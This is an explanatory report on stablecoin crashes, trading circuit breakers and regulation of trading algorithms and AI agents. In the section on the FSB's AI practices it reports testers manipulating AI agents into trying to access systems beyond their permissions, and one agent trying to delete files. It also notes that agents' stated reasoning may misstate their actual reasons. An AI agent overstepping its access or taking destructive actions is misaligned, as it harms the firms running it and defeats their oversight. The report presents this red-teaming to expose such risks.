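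Prices differed between exchanges because arbitrageurs could not correct the price on Binance. Approved firms could still redeem USDe with Ethena for about $1, but Binance had no direct link to Ethena's redemption system, and transfers in and out of the exchange were unreliable during the crash. Many traders on Binance also used USDe as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price in its own order book. Suppose a trader had 1,000 USDe and needed $700 of collateral. At 65 cents per coin, Binance would value the coins at $650 and liquidate the position, although approved firms could redeem them for about $1,000. Selling the seized coins could push the price on Binance down further.

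Binance later paid about $283 million to users who had lost money when the prices of USDe and two other tokens collapsed on its exchange. It also changed its price calculation to include redemption values. The fall of USDe probably did not start the episode, although *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls it "the record collateral-depeg cascade". By Binance's account, the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, and USDe's severe fall began around 21:36.

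Traders had little statistical warning. Before some crashes, prices take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* reports this pattern in Bitcoin's price before five of seven large cascades, but not before this one. Public data are also incomplete because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* had to infer them from trading activity and the number of open contracts.

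Another failure followed within a month, this time because of a human fund manager. In November 2025, Stream Finance disclosed that an outside manager had lost about $93 million of its assets. Stream's dollar-based token, xUSD, lost roughly three quarters of its value. The stablecoin deUSD also collapsed, because its issuer had lent much of its reserves to Stream.

### The cases compared

The coins that regained their pegs had either backing that kept most of its value during the run or a rescuer with enough money for the coin's size at the time. The time available for a rescue varied widely. US officials had a weekend to save USD Coin's bank deposits, while Iron Finance had a few hours and traders using USDe on Binance had minutes.

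| Case | Trigger | Amplifier | Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, March 2020 | Crash in ether's price | Congestion that kept bots from bidding | MakerDAO sold new MKR tokens | Over $8 million of ether sold for almost nothing |
| TerraUSD, May 2021 | Fall in LUNA's price | Withdrawals from Anchor | Secret purchases by a trading firm | Limited, as the peg returned |
| IRON, June 2021 | Large sales of TITAN | Delayed price feed | The team disabled redemptions, then reopened them | About a quarter of IRON's value and nearly all of TITAN's |
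| TerraUSD, May 2022 | Large withdrawals and sales | Creation of trillions of LUNA | About $2.5 billion of purchases, then a halt of the chain | Over $40 billion |
| USD Coin, March 2023 | Failure of a bank holding reserves | Suspended redemptions and automatic swaps into Dai | US authorities protected the bank's depositors | Mostly temporary, except for those who sold below $1 |
| USDe, October 2025 | Market crash after tariff news | Collateral valued at one exchange's price | Binance compensated users | About $283 million in compensation, including for two other tokens |

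## What trading halts have done in practice

Exchanges use circuit breakers to slow a selling spiral, which gives buyers time to arrive and trading firms time to check their programs. The breakers have usually halted trading as designed, but it is much less certain that they made any crash smaller. They can also speed up a fall if traders sell early because they expect a halt.

### How a halt works

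The US market-wide breaker depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, these thresholds would apply the next day:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

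The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges produced for the SEC, describes how a market-wide halt works. A central data system checks the index every second. Suppose the index falls 7% to 4,650 at 11:00 a.m. The system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in all stocks and stock options. At 11:15 they start to reopen each stock with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. If the index falls to 4,650 again, trading continues, because the 7% halt can occur only once a day. The next halt comes at 4,350.

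When the US stock market halted four times in March 2020, the futures exchange CME did not receive the halt system's messages. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded.

Individual US stocks have price bands, known as limit up-limit down. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell below $95. If sellers offer shares at $95 for 15 seconds without finding enough buyers, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes. The band moves with the price, so it catches sudden falls but not steady ones. A stock that lost 0.5% every minute would stay within its band and be down 26% after an hour.

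Futures exchanges also use very short pauses, such as the five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash, and price limits, which let trading continue but not below a set price. South Korea has a narrower tool called a sidecar. As Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, when index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the sidecar suspends program-trading orders in the same direction on the main stock market for five minutes. Individual investors can keep trading.

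### Fund prices on August 24, 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, amid fears about China's economy. The S&P 500 fell less than 6%, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. But the price bands caused more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Most such products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

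Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some of the funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Arbitrageurs normally prevent this. If a fund holds $100 of shares and trades at $80, they can buy the fund and sell the shares. But when some of those shares have not opened or are halted, arbitrageurs cannot be sure what the fund is worth, and they cannot sell everything it holds. Halting one security can therefore make the price of another less accurate.

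The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff put part of the blame on market orders, opening procedures and trading rules. Exchanges had no uniform approach, according to Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*.

Reopening rules still mattered in March 2020. Two exchanges would not reopen a fund at a price outside a set range, and extended the reopening auction if necessary. Their funds were less likely to hit a price band again within half an hour than funds on exchanges without this rule. This suggests that the rule helped, but different exchanges list different funds, which may explain some of the difference.

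### Thresholds that were too close together

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2016), trading stopped for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%.

On January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5% shortly after 1:10 p.m. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the market could close, and the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes (Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016)). On January 7, the index hit both thresholds within 14 minutes of trading, or 29 minutes including the halt (the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016)). The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, saying it had amplified volatility.

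The United States had made a similar mistake with its first circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, which were set at fixed numbers of points in the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. It lost another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little sign of a liquidity shortage to justify a halt.

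| Rule | First halt | Closure for the day | Further fall needed after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% |
| US, since 2012 | 7% | 20% | 14.0% |

After the first halt in China, an investor who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. After a first halt in today's US market, an investor would have much less reason to hurry, because the index would have to fall another 14% before trading closed for the day.

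The breaker was probably not the only reason Chinese shares fell, since China's currency was weakening and a six-month ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. But these pressures existed before the first halt on January 4, so they cannot easily explain why selling became so much faster right after it. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examine prices, volatility and traders' behavior on the two days and also criticize the breaker.

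### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread. Each halt came at the 7% threshold, and none of the falls reached the next threshold of 13%.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
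| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but the halts did not cause a rush like the one in China. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as much volume as an ordinary opening auction in January.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It measured volatility by how much the midpoint between bid and ask changed from one second to the next. Volatility was high at the opening and fell quickly after trading resumed. In its summary, the group reports that volatility returned to January levels, but in its detailed analysis it reports this mainly for exchange-traded funds. The volatility of stocks fell only to the level of other days that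 spring, which was still turbulent. The group also had an interest in a favorable verdict, since it consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, with advisers from large trading firms.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found less favorable results, with volatility and spreads increasing immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the paper's overall view of the halts is positive. The two findings on volatility could both be correct if volatility jumped for a few minutes and then subsided.

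The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that returns stabilized after the halts, but it agrees that spreads widened, as Investment Executive reports. An investor who had to sell right after a halt therefore paid more to trade.

Individual stocks also hit their bands much more often. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of listed stocks were paused at least once that March, compared with 1.4% in January. After the market-wide halts, more of these pauses followed sharp rises than sharp falls, which suggests that some stocks had reopened too low.

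### The magnet effect

If traders expect a halt, they may sell sooner in case they can't sell later. Their sales push the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt, which is known as the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in theory that halts can increase price swings this way.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect without assuming panic. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about a stock's future, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. The risk of borrowing is tolerable while the market is open, because they can sell if bad news arrives. They cannot sell during a halt, so they must reduce their borrowing before it begins. To do this, they sell shares to the pessimists, who will pay only a lower price.

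A simplified example shows why volatility rises near the threshold. Let *F* be the stock's price if no breaker existed, and suppose the price in a halt would be $3 lower because only the pessimists' valuation counts. If *π* is the probability of a halt, the price today is roughly

*P* = *F* − 3*π*

Suppose the halt threshold is $93. Bad news lowers *F* from $96 to $95 and raises the probability of a halt from 20% to 50%. The price then falls from $95.40 to $93.50. News that lowered *F* by $1 has lowered the price by $1.90, to within 50 cents of a halt.

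In the full model, as the market nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading activity jumps and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a breaker also tends to lower the share price. These effects should be weaker for a 15-minute halt than for a closure that lasts until the next day, because borrowers have less time to build up losses while they cannot trade. Breakers can still benefit investors overall if they prevent enough harmful speculation.

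Evidence from real markets is mixed. The 2015 paper *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* cites studies that found a magnet effect near price limits on individual stocks in Taiwan and Korea. It also cites a study of US bond futures that found prices tended to reverse instead. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calmed down near the limits. These limits apply to single securities, so the findings are only indirect evidence about a breaker that stops a whole market.

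Global Trading reports the trade body's finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. The exchanges' working group also rejects a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. It points out that the index fell more than 7% only after trading reopened, and that it never fell 13%, though it came within a percentage point on March 16.

The group's argument is stronger for the 13% threshold than for the 7% one. Evidence from after a halt cannot show whether traders rushed to sell before it. The March 16 halt came one second after the market opened, so there was almost no lead-up to study. Only the March 18 halt followed a gradual decline, which lasted about two hours. In the minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to normal in most groups of securities. This is useful evidence against a rush to sell, but it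 comes from a single day.

### What would have happened without the halt

Nobody can observe how March 16, 2020 would have gone without a trading halt. Comparing it with ordinary days is misleading because circuit breakers trigger only on days with unusually bad news. Prices may keep falling after a halt because of that news, and volatility tends to subside after a peak anyway, so the comparison can make the halt look either harmful or helpful.

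By late September 2026, sidecars had interrupted program trading on South Korea's main market 49 times that year, nearly double the 26 in the crisis year of 2008 (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after a sidecar and triggered a full halt. On November 6, the full halt came first. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the exchange imposed its tenth halt of the year at 9:03 a.m., for 20 minutes, after an 8% fall. A sidecar followed at 9:34, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

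Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and that investors rush to trade before it begins. Both effects are plausible, but the number of pauses mainly reflects how volatile the market was. A fairer test would compare days when futures fell slightly less than 5% with days when they fell slightly more.

Chen and colleagues used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the breaker at each moment, so they did not have to rely on the few actual halts, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The threshold depends on the previous day's close, so the same recent fall can leave the market at different distances from it. An index that rises 3% in the morning and then loses that gain is still 7% from a halt, while one that starts flat and falls 3% is only 4% away. Researchers can compare volatility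 in the two cases. A weakness of this method is that a market close to the threshold has usually had a bad day, and bad days are volatile even without a breaker.

Single-stock halts happen more often than market-wide halts, and researchers can compare the halted stock with others that are still trading. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) found that halts may not improve trading in the halted stock but can stop its problems from spreading to other stocks in a falling market.

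*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated the same crash with and without a halt. Mistaken orders started the fall, and stop-loss sales deepened it. With matching settings, price limits and circuit breakers were about equally good at preventing the fall. This supports using halts against errors like Citigroup's in 2022, when the low price was a mistake. After real bad news, a halt can delay a necessary fall. Winkelmann (2025) finds signs of this problem in E-mini futures, where prices took longer to reach a new level and then overshot it.

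### Crypto markets and AI agents

Crypto markets trade around the clock on many exchanges and have no common halt. Backpack Learn's *Circuit breakers*, a guide from a crypto company, lists the measures that individual exchanges use instead, including price bands, slower liquidations and insurance funds. The lessons from stock markets are therefore untested inferences when applied to crypto.

The main problem with trading halts is probably that traders can go elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model, fear of a halt drives traders from the main market to a smaller one, where prices then swing more. If one crypto exchange halted trading, its customers could sell on another, and arbitrageurs could no longer keep the two prices together. USDe's price on Binance diverged from its price elsewhere in October 2025 even without a formal halt. Blockchain lending contracts would also keep liquidating loans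 during a halt, perhaps using an outdated price.

A crypto circuit breaker would also need a different reference price, because crypto trades around the clock and has no daily close. Exchanges could use a moving average, as US price bands do, but then a steady decline would not trigger a halt. An agreement among the large exchanges would still not cover automated market makers, unless their contracts contained a protocol pause.

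AI agents raise another problem because the thresholds for halts are public. A learning algorithm could track how close the market is to a halt and learn that selling before it is profitable, much as the simulated speculators learned price triggers. If many agents learned this, the magnet effect could become stronger and faster.

However, halts are so rare that this is difficult to learn from real trading. The US market had only five days with market-wide halts between 1988 and 2020. With a learning rate of 0.01, five experiences of a situation move a Q-value only about 5% of the way to its correct level. Korea's 49 sidecars would move it about 39%. An algorithm could get far more practice in a simulation, and a language-model agent could read about the magnet effect and act on it.

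In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a single-stock breaker made a crash less severe, but the agents could not learn to sell before a halt. The result therefore does not settle whether a breaker would also help if they could. A stronger test would give agents the halt threshold and compare their trades with those of agents without it.

Exchanges could also make halts depend on liquidity instead of price. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a market that stops when liquidity drops below a set level. Such a halt would address the shortage of buyers directly but might not remove the magnet effect. Market makers who expected a halt could cancel their orders early, which would bring the halt closer.

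## Rules for trading algorithms and AI agents

Trading halts begin only after prices have moved. Most legal controls on automated trading apply earlier, to the firm that runs an algorithm or the broker that sends its orders to an exchange. Few of these rules mention AI, but they cover orders from any source, including AI agents.

### American rules for shares and futures

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule, which was in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) lists what a broker's controls must do:

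- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates
- restrict access to people and accounts the broker has approved
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a hedge fund's trading agent cannot raise its own credit limit. The broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker but remains responsible for them.

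The market access rule requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls but specifies no dollar amounts, so a broker can formally comply with limits that are far too high. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, treats periodic testing as the basis for that certification. Brokers' staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must also register with FINRA.

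FINRA has begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA's 2026 oversight report advises brokers to monitor what agents can access, log their actions and decisions, restrict their behavior and define when a person must be involved. FINRA also warns that a badly designed reward can lead an agent to harm investors or markets. This is guidance, and brokers can follow it in very different ways.

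Futures exchanges have more discretion. In December 2020, the CFTC voted three to two to adopt electronic trading principles that let each exchange decide how to comply. The principles require an exchange to have rules against disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

To investigate trading after the fact, American regulators use the consolidated audit trail, a database that the SEC ordered in 2012 because reconstructing the Flash Crash had been so slow. Brokers and exchanges report every stage of an order for shares or stock options, from its arrival to its execution or cancellation. The database leaves out futures, so regulators could not use it alone to trace a crash that spread from E-mini futures to shares. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting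 AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* notes that some submissions are still incomplete, inaccurate or late.

### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union's rules are more detailed. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer makes decisions such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human intervention. A language-model agent that sends its own orders fits this definition. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has set out investment firms' duties since January 2018.

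Firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after any substantial update. Every year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. They must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the standard calls "kill functionality". They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Once a year, risk managers write a report assessing the firm's algorithms and controls, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. A 2024 revision of MiFID II changed the rules on exchanges' trading halts but left these duties in place.

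The retesting rule suits programs that change only when a programmer edits them. A learning algorithm that is still being trained changes a little after every trade, and the supplier of a language model may update it without any action by the trading firm. The standard does not define how many small changes add up to a substantial update.

European records do more to identify algorithms. A firm's report of a trade includes one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed the trade. An investigator can therefore learn that an algorithm chose the trade, but the code doesn't show whether it was a fixed formula or a language model. High-frequency traders must keep detailed records of their orders for five years.

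Britain kept the EU standard when it left the bloc. Since 2018, the PRA has also expected banks to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms and test their kill switches. Under a separate British regime, named senior managers are personally accountable for their areas of the business, and staff who approve the use of a trading algorithm need a certificate of fitness from their firm.

These European duties mostly fall on firms. India has gone further in regulating private investors' algorithms. A February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, has applied to all brokers since April 2026. Orders that an investor's program sends to a broker carry an identifier, and the exchange can use a kill switch to stop a single algorithm. Investors who build their own programs must register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second. A company that sells an algorithm without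 revealing its logic must register as a research analyst, keep a report on the strategy and re-register the algorithm if the logic changes.

The ten-order threshold covers fast programs but may miss slower ones that influence the market. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation traded at most once every four minutes, so an Indian investor could build one without registering it, even though thousands of such agents could sell at the same time.

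### Following one faulty order

Suppose a hedge fund's AI agent is supposed to sell 5,000 shares at $40 each, worth $200,000. It adds three zeros by mistake and orders the sale of 5 million, worth $200 million. A limit on the order's total value would reject it at once. If the fund has no such limit, its execution program might split the sale into 10,000 orders of 500 shares and send ten per second. Each order is worth $20,000, so a control that checks orders one by one would treat it as ordinary.

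The table assumes that every order trades immediately at $40. Apart from the EU's five-second deadline for alerts, the amounts and times are invented.

| Time | Shares sold so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $200,000 | The sale reaches the intended size |
| 5 seconds | $1 million | The sale passes the fund's threshold for an alert |
| 10 seconds | $2 million | The alert must have appeared under the EU standard |
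| 40 seconds | $8 million | A trader who needs 30 seconds to react uses the kill switch |
| 50 seconds | $10 million | The broker's credit limit blocks further orders |

The trader acts only ten seconds before the broker's limit would have taken effect, and by then the fund has sold $7.8 million of shares by mistake. A kill switch cannot undo those trades. The EU standard also requires an automatic throttle, which disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a person turns it back on. Set to 100 executions, the throttle would have stopped the sale after ten seconds, without anyone having to read the alert.

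Testing might not have prevented the mistake. A rule-based algorithm that adds three zeros will usually do so every time it meets the same conditions, but a language-model agent might do it only once in 5,000 orders. A test of 1,000 orders would then have an 82% chance of missing the error. The audit trail and the annual review would come too late to stop this order, although they could lead the fund to add the missing limit.

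None of these controls would stop a sale of the right size made for a bad reason. If the agent had sold 5,000 shares because of a fake headline, the order would have passed every check.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT (short for "automated trading"), which would have made some trading firms register, test their algorithms and put limits on their orders. The most bitterly disputed part would have made them store their source code and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena.

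Supporters argued that investigators sometimes need the code to explain a disruption. In Knight's failure, for example, trading records could show the flood of orders but not the old function that caused it. Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable secret and that it could leak from a government database. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, objected that inspection without a subpoena would deprive the code's owners of due process.

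In November 2016, the CFTC proposed a compromise version of Regulation AT that would require its commissioners to approve each request for code and would cover only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Giancarlo still opposed it, and he became the agency's chairman the following year. In 2020, the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and instead adopted the electronic trading principles, which give it no new access to code.

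The secrecy objection was reasonable for routine inspections but weaker for investigations after a disruption, when an approved request could have been limited to the relevant program. The dispute also matters less for AI, because source code explains less of what an AI system does. A Q-learning trader's strategy, for example, is in its table of learned values rather than its code. To reconstruct a language-model agent's trade, an investigator would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the news it read and the results from its tools. The model may belong to an outside supplier, and running it again may produce a different answer.

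A useful audit of an AI agent depends on what the firm recorded when the agent traded. A log of the agent's reasoning helps, but the agent's explanation may not give the actual reason for its choice. Records of the information the agent received and the orders it sent are more dependable.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly leaves trading out

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. In finance, the high-risk list covers programs that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not trading programs. The Act could therefore require a bank to provide human oversight of a program that decides on a $5,000 loan but not of one that trades $500 million of shares. The trading program would still have to meet the MiFID II standard.

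The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas the Act already covers and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Market instability does not fit that test well. The Act places separate duties on the suppliers of general-purpose models, such as those behind many trading agents. These duties concern the model, so they would not limit how many shares a trading firm's agent may sell.

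### Britain's argument over "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee asked for stress tests of how firms would cope with AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight by the end of the year.

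The Bank rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, points to the principles it issued in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, which were written to apply to any technology. She adds that supervisors made AI a priority for 2026 and that firms have welcomed the flexible approach. The firms' approval is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough, since stricter rules would cost them money. The principles apply only to banks, but hedge funds and specialist trading firms do much of the automated trading.

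The committee and the Bank were partly talking about different things when they discussed stress tests. The committee wanted to know whether firms were ready for a shock caused by AI. In its scenario analysis, the Bank mainly examines how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and asset prices, for example if AI companies' shares collapsed. It is studying herding among trading agents in a separate research project that uses simulations. Breeden agrees that stress tests are valuable but does not commit the Bank to testing individual firms against a sell-off by AI agents.

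The proposed oversight of suppliers relies on powers that already exist. In November 2024, regulators published rules for "critical third parties", outside companies whose failure could threaten financial stability, but the Treasury has to choose which companies they cover. It had chosen none by the time the Bank replied. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a Treasury minister expected the first decisions in 2026 but would not name the candidates. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she could not understand the delay. Under a similar law, the EU had already named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

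This oversight would mostly address outages and cyberattacks. A supplier could meet every reliability requirement and still provide the model that leads hundreds of firms to sell at once.

### Twelve voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, published its final list of 12 recommended practices for AI on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that four cover a firm's overall governance and eight cover how it manages AI systems, from selection to daily use. The practices are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

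The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives advice on agents that is more specific than most existing trading rules. It suggests that firms give each agent its own identifier, require a person's approval for transactions above a certain value and keep an audit trail of the agent's actions. It also recommends looking for "rubber-stamping", where reviewers approve everything an agent proposes. A kill switch can shut a system down completely or return control to people in stages.

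Testing can reveal problems with AI systems before they cause harm, as two cases show. A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business but postponed using it after tests showed that it did not consistently outperform the existing model and was hard to assess. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete files.

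In its June announcement, the FSB (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed the practices for recent risks from the most advanced AI models, though some would help. The final version added material on agents, documentation and suppliers. Many firms still lack even basic controls. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

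### Thirteen questions for the SEC

American rules are least clear about retail investors who connect an outside company's agent to a brokerage account. The broker's market access controls still apply to the orders, but brokers state in their disclosures that they do not supervise or audit the agents. Two senior Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee and five colleagues sent 13 questions about this to the SEC on June 23 (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

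The letter asks whether a broker has fewer duties when a customer uses an outside agent, and at what point an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. It also asks whether the SEC has required limits on funding or order size, and whether it has studied the risk of herding among agents trained on similar data. Finally, it asks whether Congress needs to give the SEC more powers.

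The lawmakers urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The agency had withdrawn the proposal in June 2025. They asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public response as of August 13. No later one is known, though the SEC may have replied privately. Without a public answer, an investor whose agent makes a ruinous trade cannot easily tell whether the broker or the developer is liable, or neither.

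### Can firm-by-firm rules prevent a joint sell-off?

Regulators who favor technology-neutral rules have a good argument when the problem is a single firm's mistake. A credit limit blocks an oversized order whether a person, a formula or a language model produced it, and the limit does not become outdated when a new kind of AI appears. Making a named manager accountable also prevents a firm from blaming its software.

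Critics argue that many correct decisions can add up to a crash. In one of Wang and Saxena's experiments, a single fake headline crashed the simulated market in every run with 400 agents. Each agent had 300 shares to sell, worth about $30,000 in total. If the agents' owners were spread evenly over 40 brokers, each broker would see ten ordinary sales totaling about $300,000. Every customer would be within their credit limit, and an auditor checking any one broker would find nothing wrong. The exchange might not catch the problem either, because the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

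Holding managers accountable does not remove collective risks, because each manager's duty is to their own firm, which may be safest if its agent sells early in a crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) acknowledges that these risks can remain even when individual firms are well supervised. Computer Weekly reports that by the summer of 2026 Breeden was publicly asking whether technology-neutral rules were still enough.

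However, the same simulation offers some support for firm-level rules. The order freezes and loss limits described earlier also prevented the headline crash when every agent had them, whereas stop-losses backfired. Regulators may therefore be able to reduce joint selling through rules for individual firms, but they would have to choose those rules by testing what happens when every firm follows them. The market access rule and the MiFID II standard instead leave each firm to set most of its limits according to its own risks.

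## Rules for stablecoins

Stablecoin laws mostly regulate a coin's backing rather than its trading. The United States, the European Union and Hong Kong all require licensed issuers to back their coins fully with outside assets, so none of them would license a coin like TerraUSD. They differ on whether someone may still sell such a coin without a license.

### What American law requires

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) is the first comprehensive federal law on stablecoins. President Trump signed it in July 2025, but it takes effect on January 18, 2027. From that date, only approved issuers may issue what the Act calls payment stablecoins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing one without approval risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to five years in prison.

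An approved issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins. The permitted reserves include:

- cash and balances at the Federal Reserve
- bank deposits that the issuer can withdraw on demand
- US government debt with at most 93 days left to run
- overnight loans secured by US government debt
- money market funds that invest only in permitted assets

The 93-day limit keeps losses small when interest rates rise. If rates rise by one percentage point, debt that matures in 93 days loses about 0.25% of its value, while a ten-year bond loses roughly 8%.

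A backing token such as LUNA is not on the list. In the simplified run model described earlier, a coin could survive a full run only if its backing would be worth at least as much as the coins even if nobody wanted the coins, and the Act makes this condition a legal requirement.

Issuers must also publish a redemption policy and give seven days' notice before changing a fee, whereas TerraUSD's fee rose during the run. Only a regulator may impose discretionary limits on timely redemption, which moves one form of human override from the company to the government. Issuers may not pay interest to people just for holding a coin. This ban might not have stopped TerraUSD's growth, because the interest came from Anchor, a separate lending program.

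Regulators had until July 18, 2026 to write the detailed rules, and several missed the deadline. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its main rule on October 21, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). It covers reserves, redemption, risk management, audits and capital. Rules on money laundering and sanctions will follow separately. The Federal Reserve did not propose its rules until late September, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, and no final version is known. The GENIUS Act will probably take effect with some rules unfinished.

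### Coins that pay in tokens

The Act does not ban algorithmic stablecoins. It defines a payment stablecoin as one that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of national currency or bank deposits. TerraUSD holders could instead redeem each coin for a dollar's worth of LUNA, another cryptocurrency. A similar coin would probably fall outside the definition, and its issuer would then need no approval and have no duty to hold reserves.

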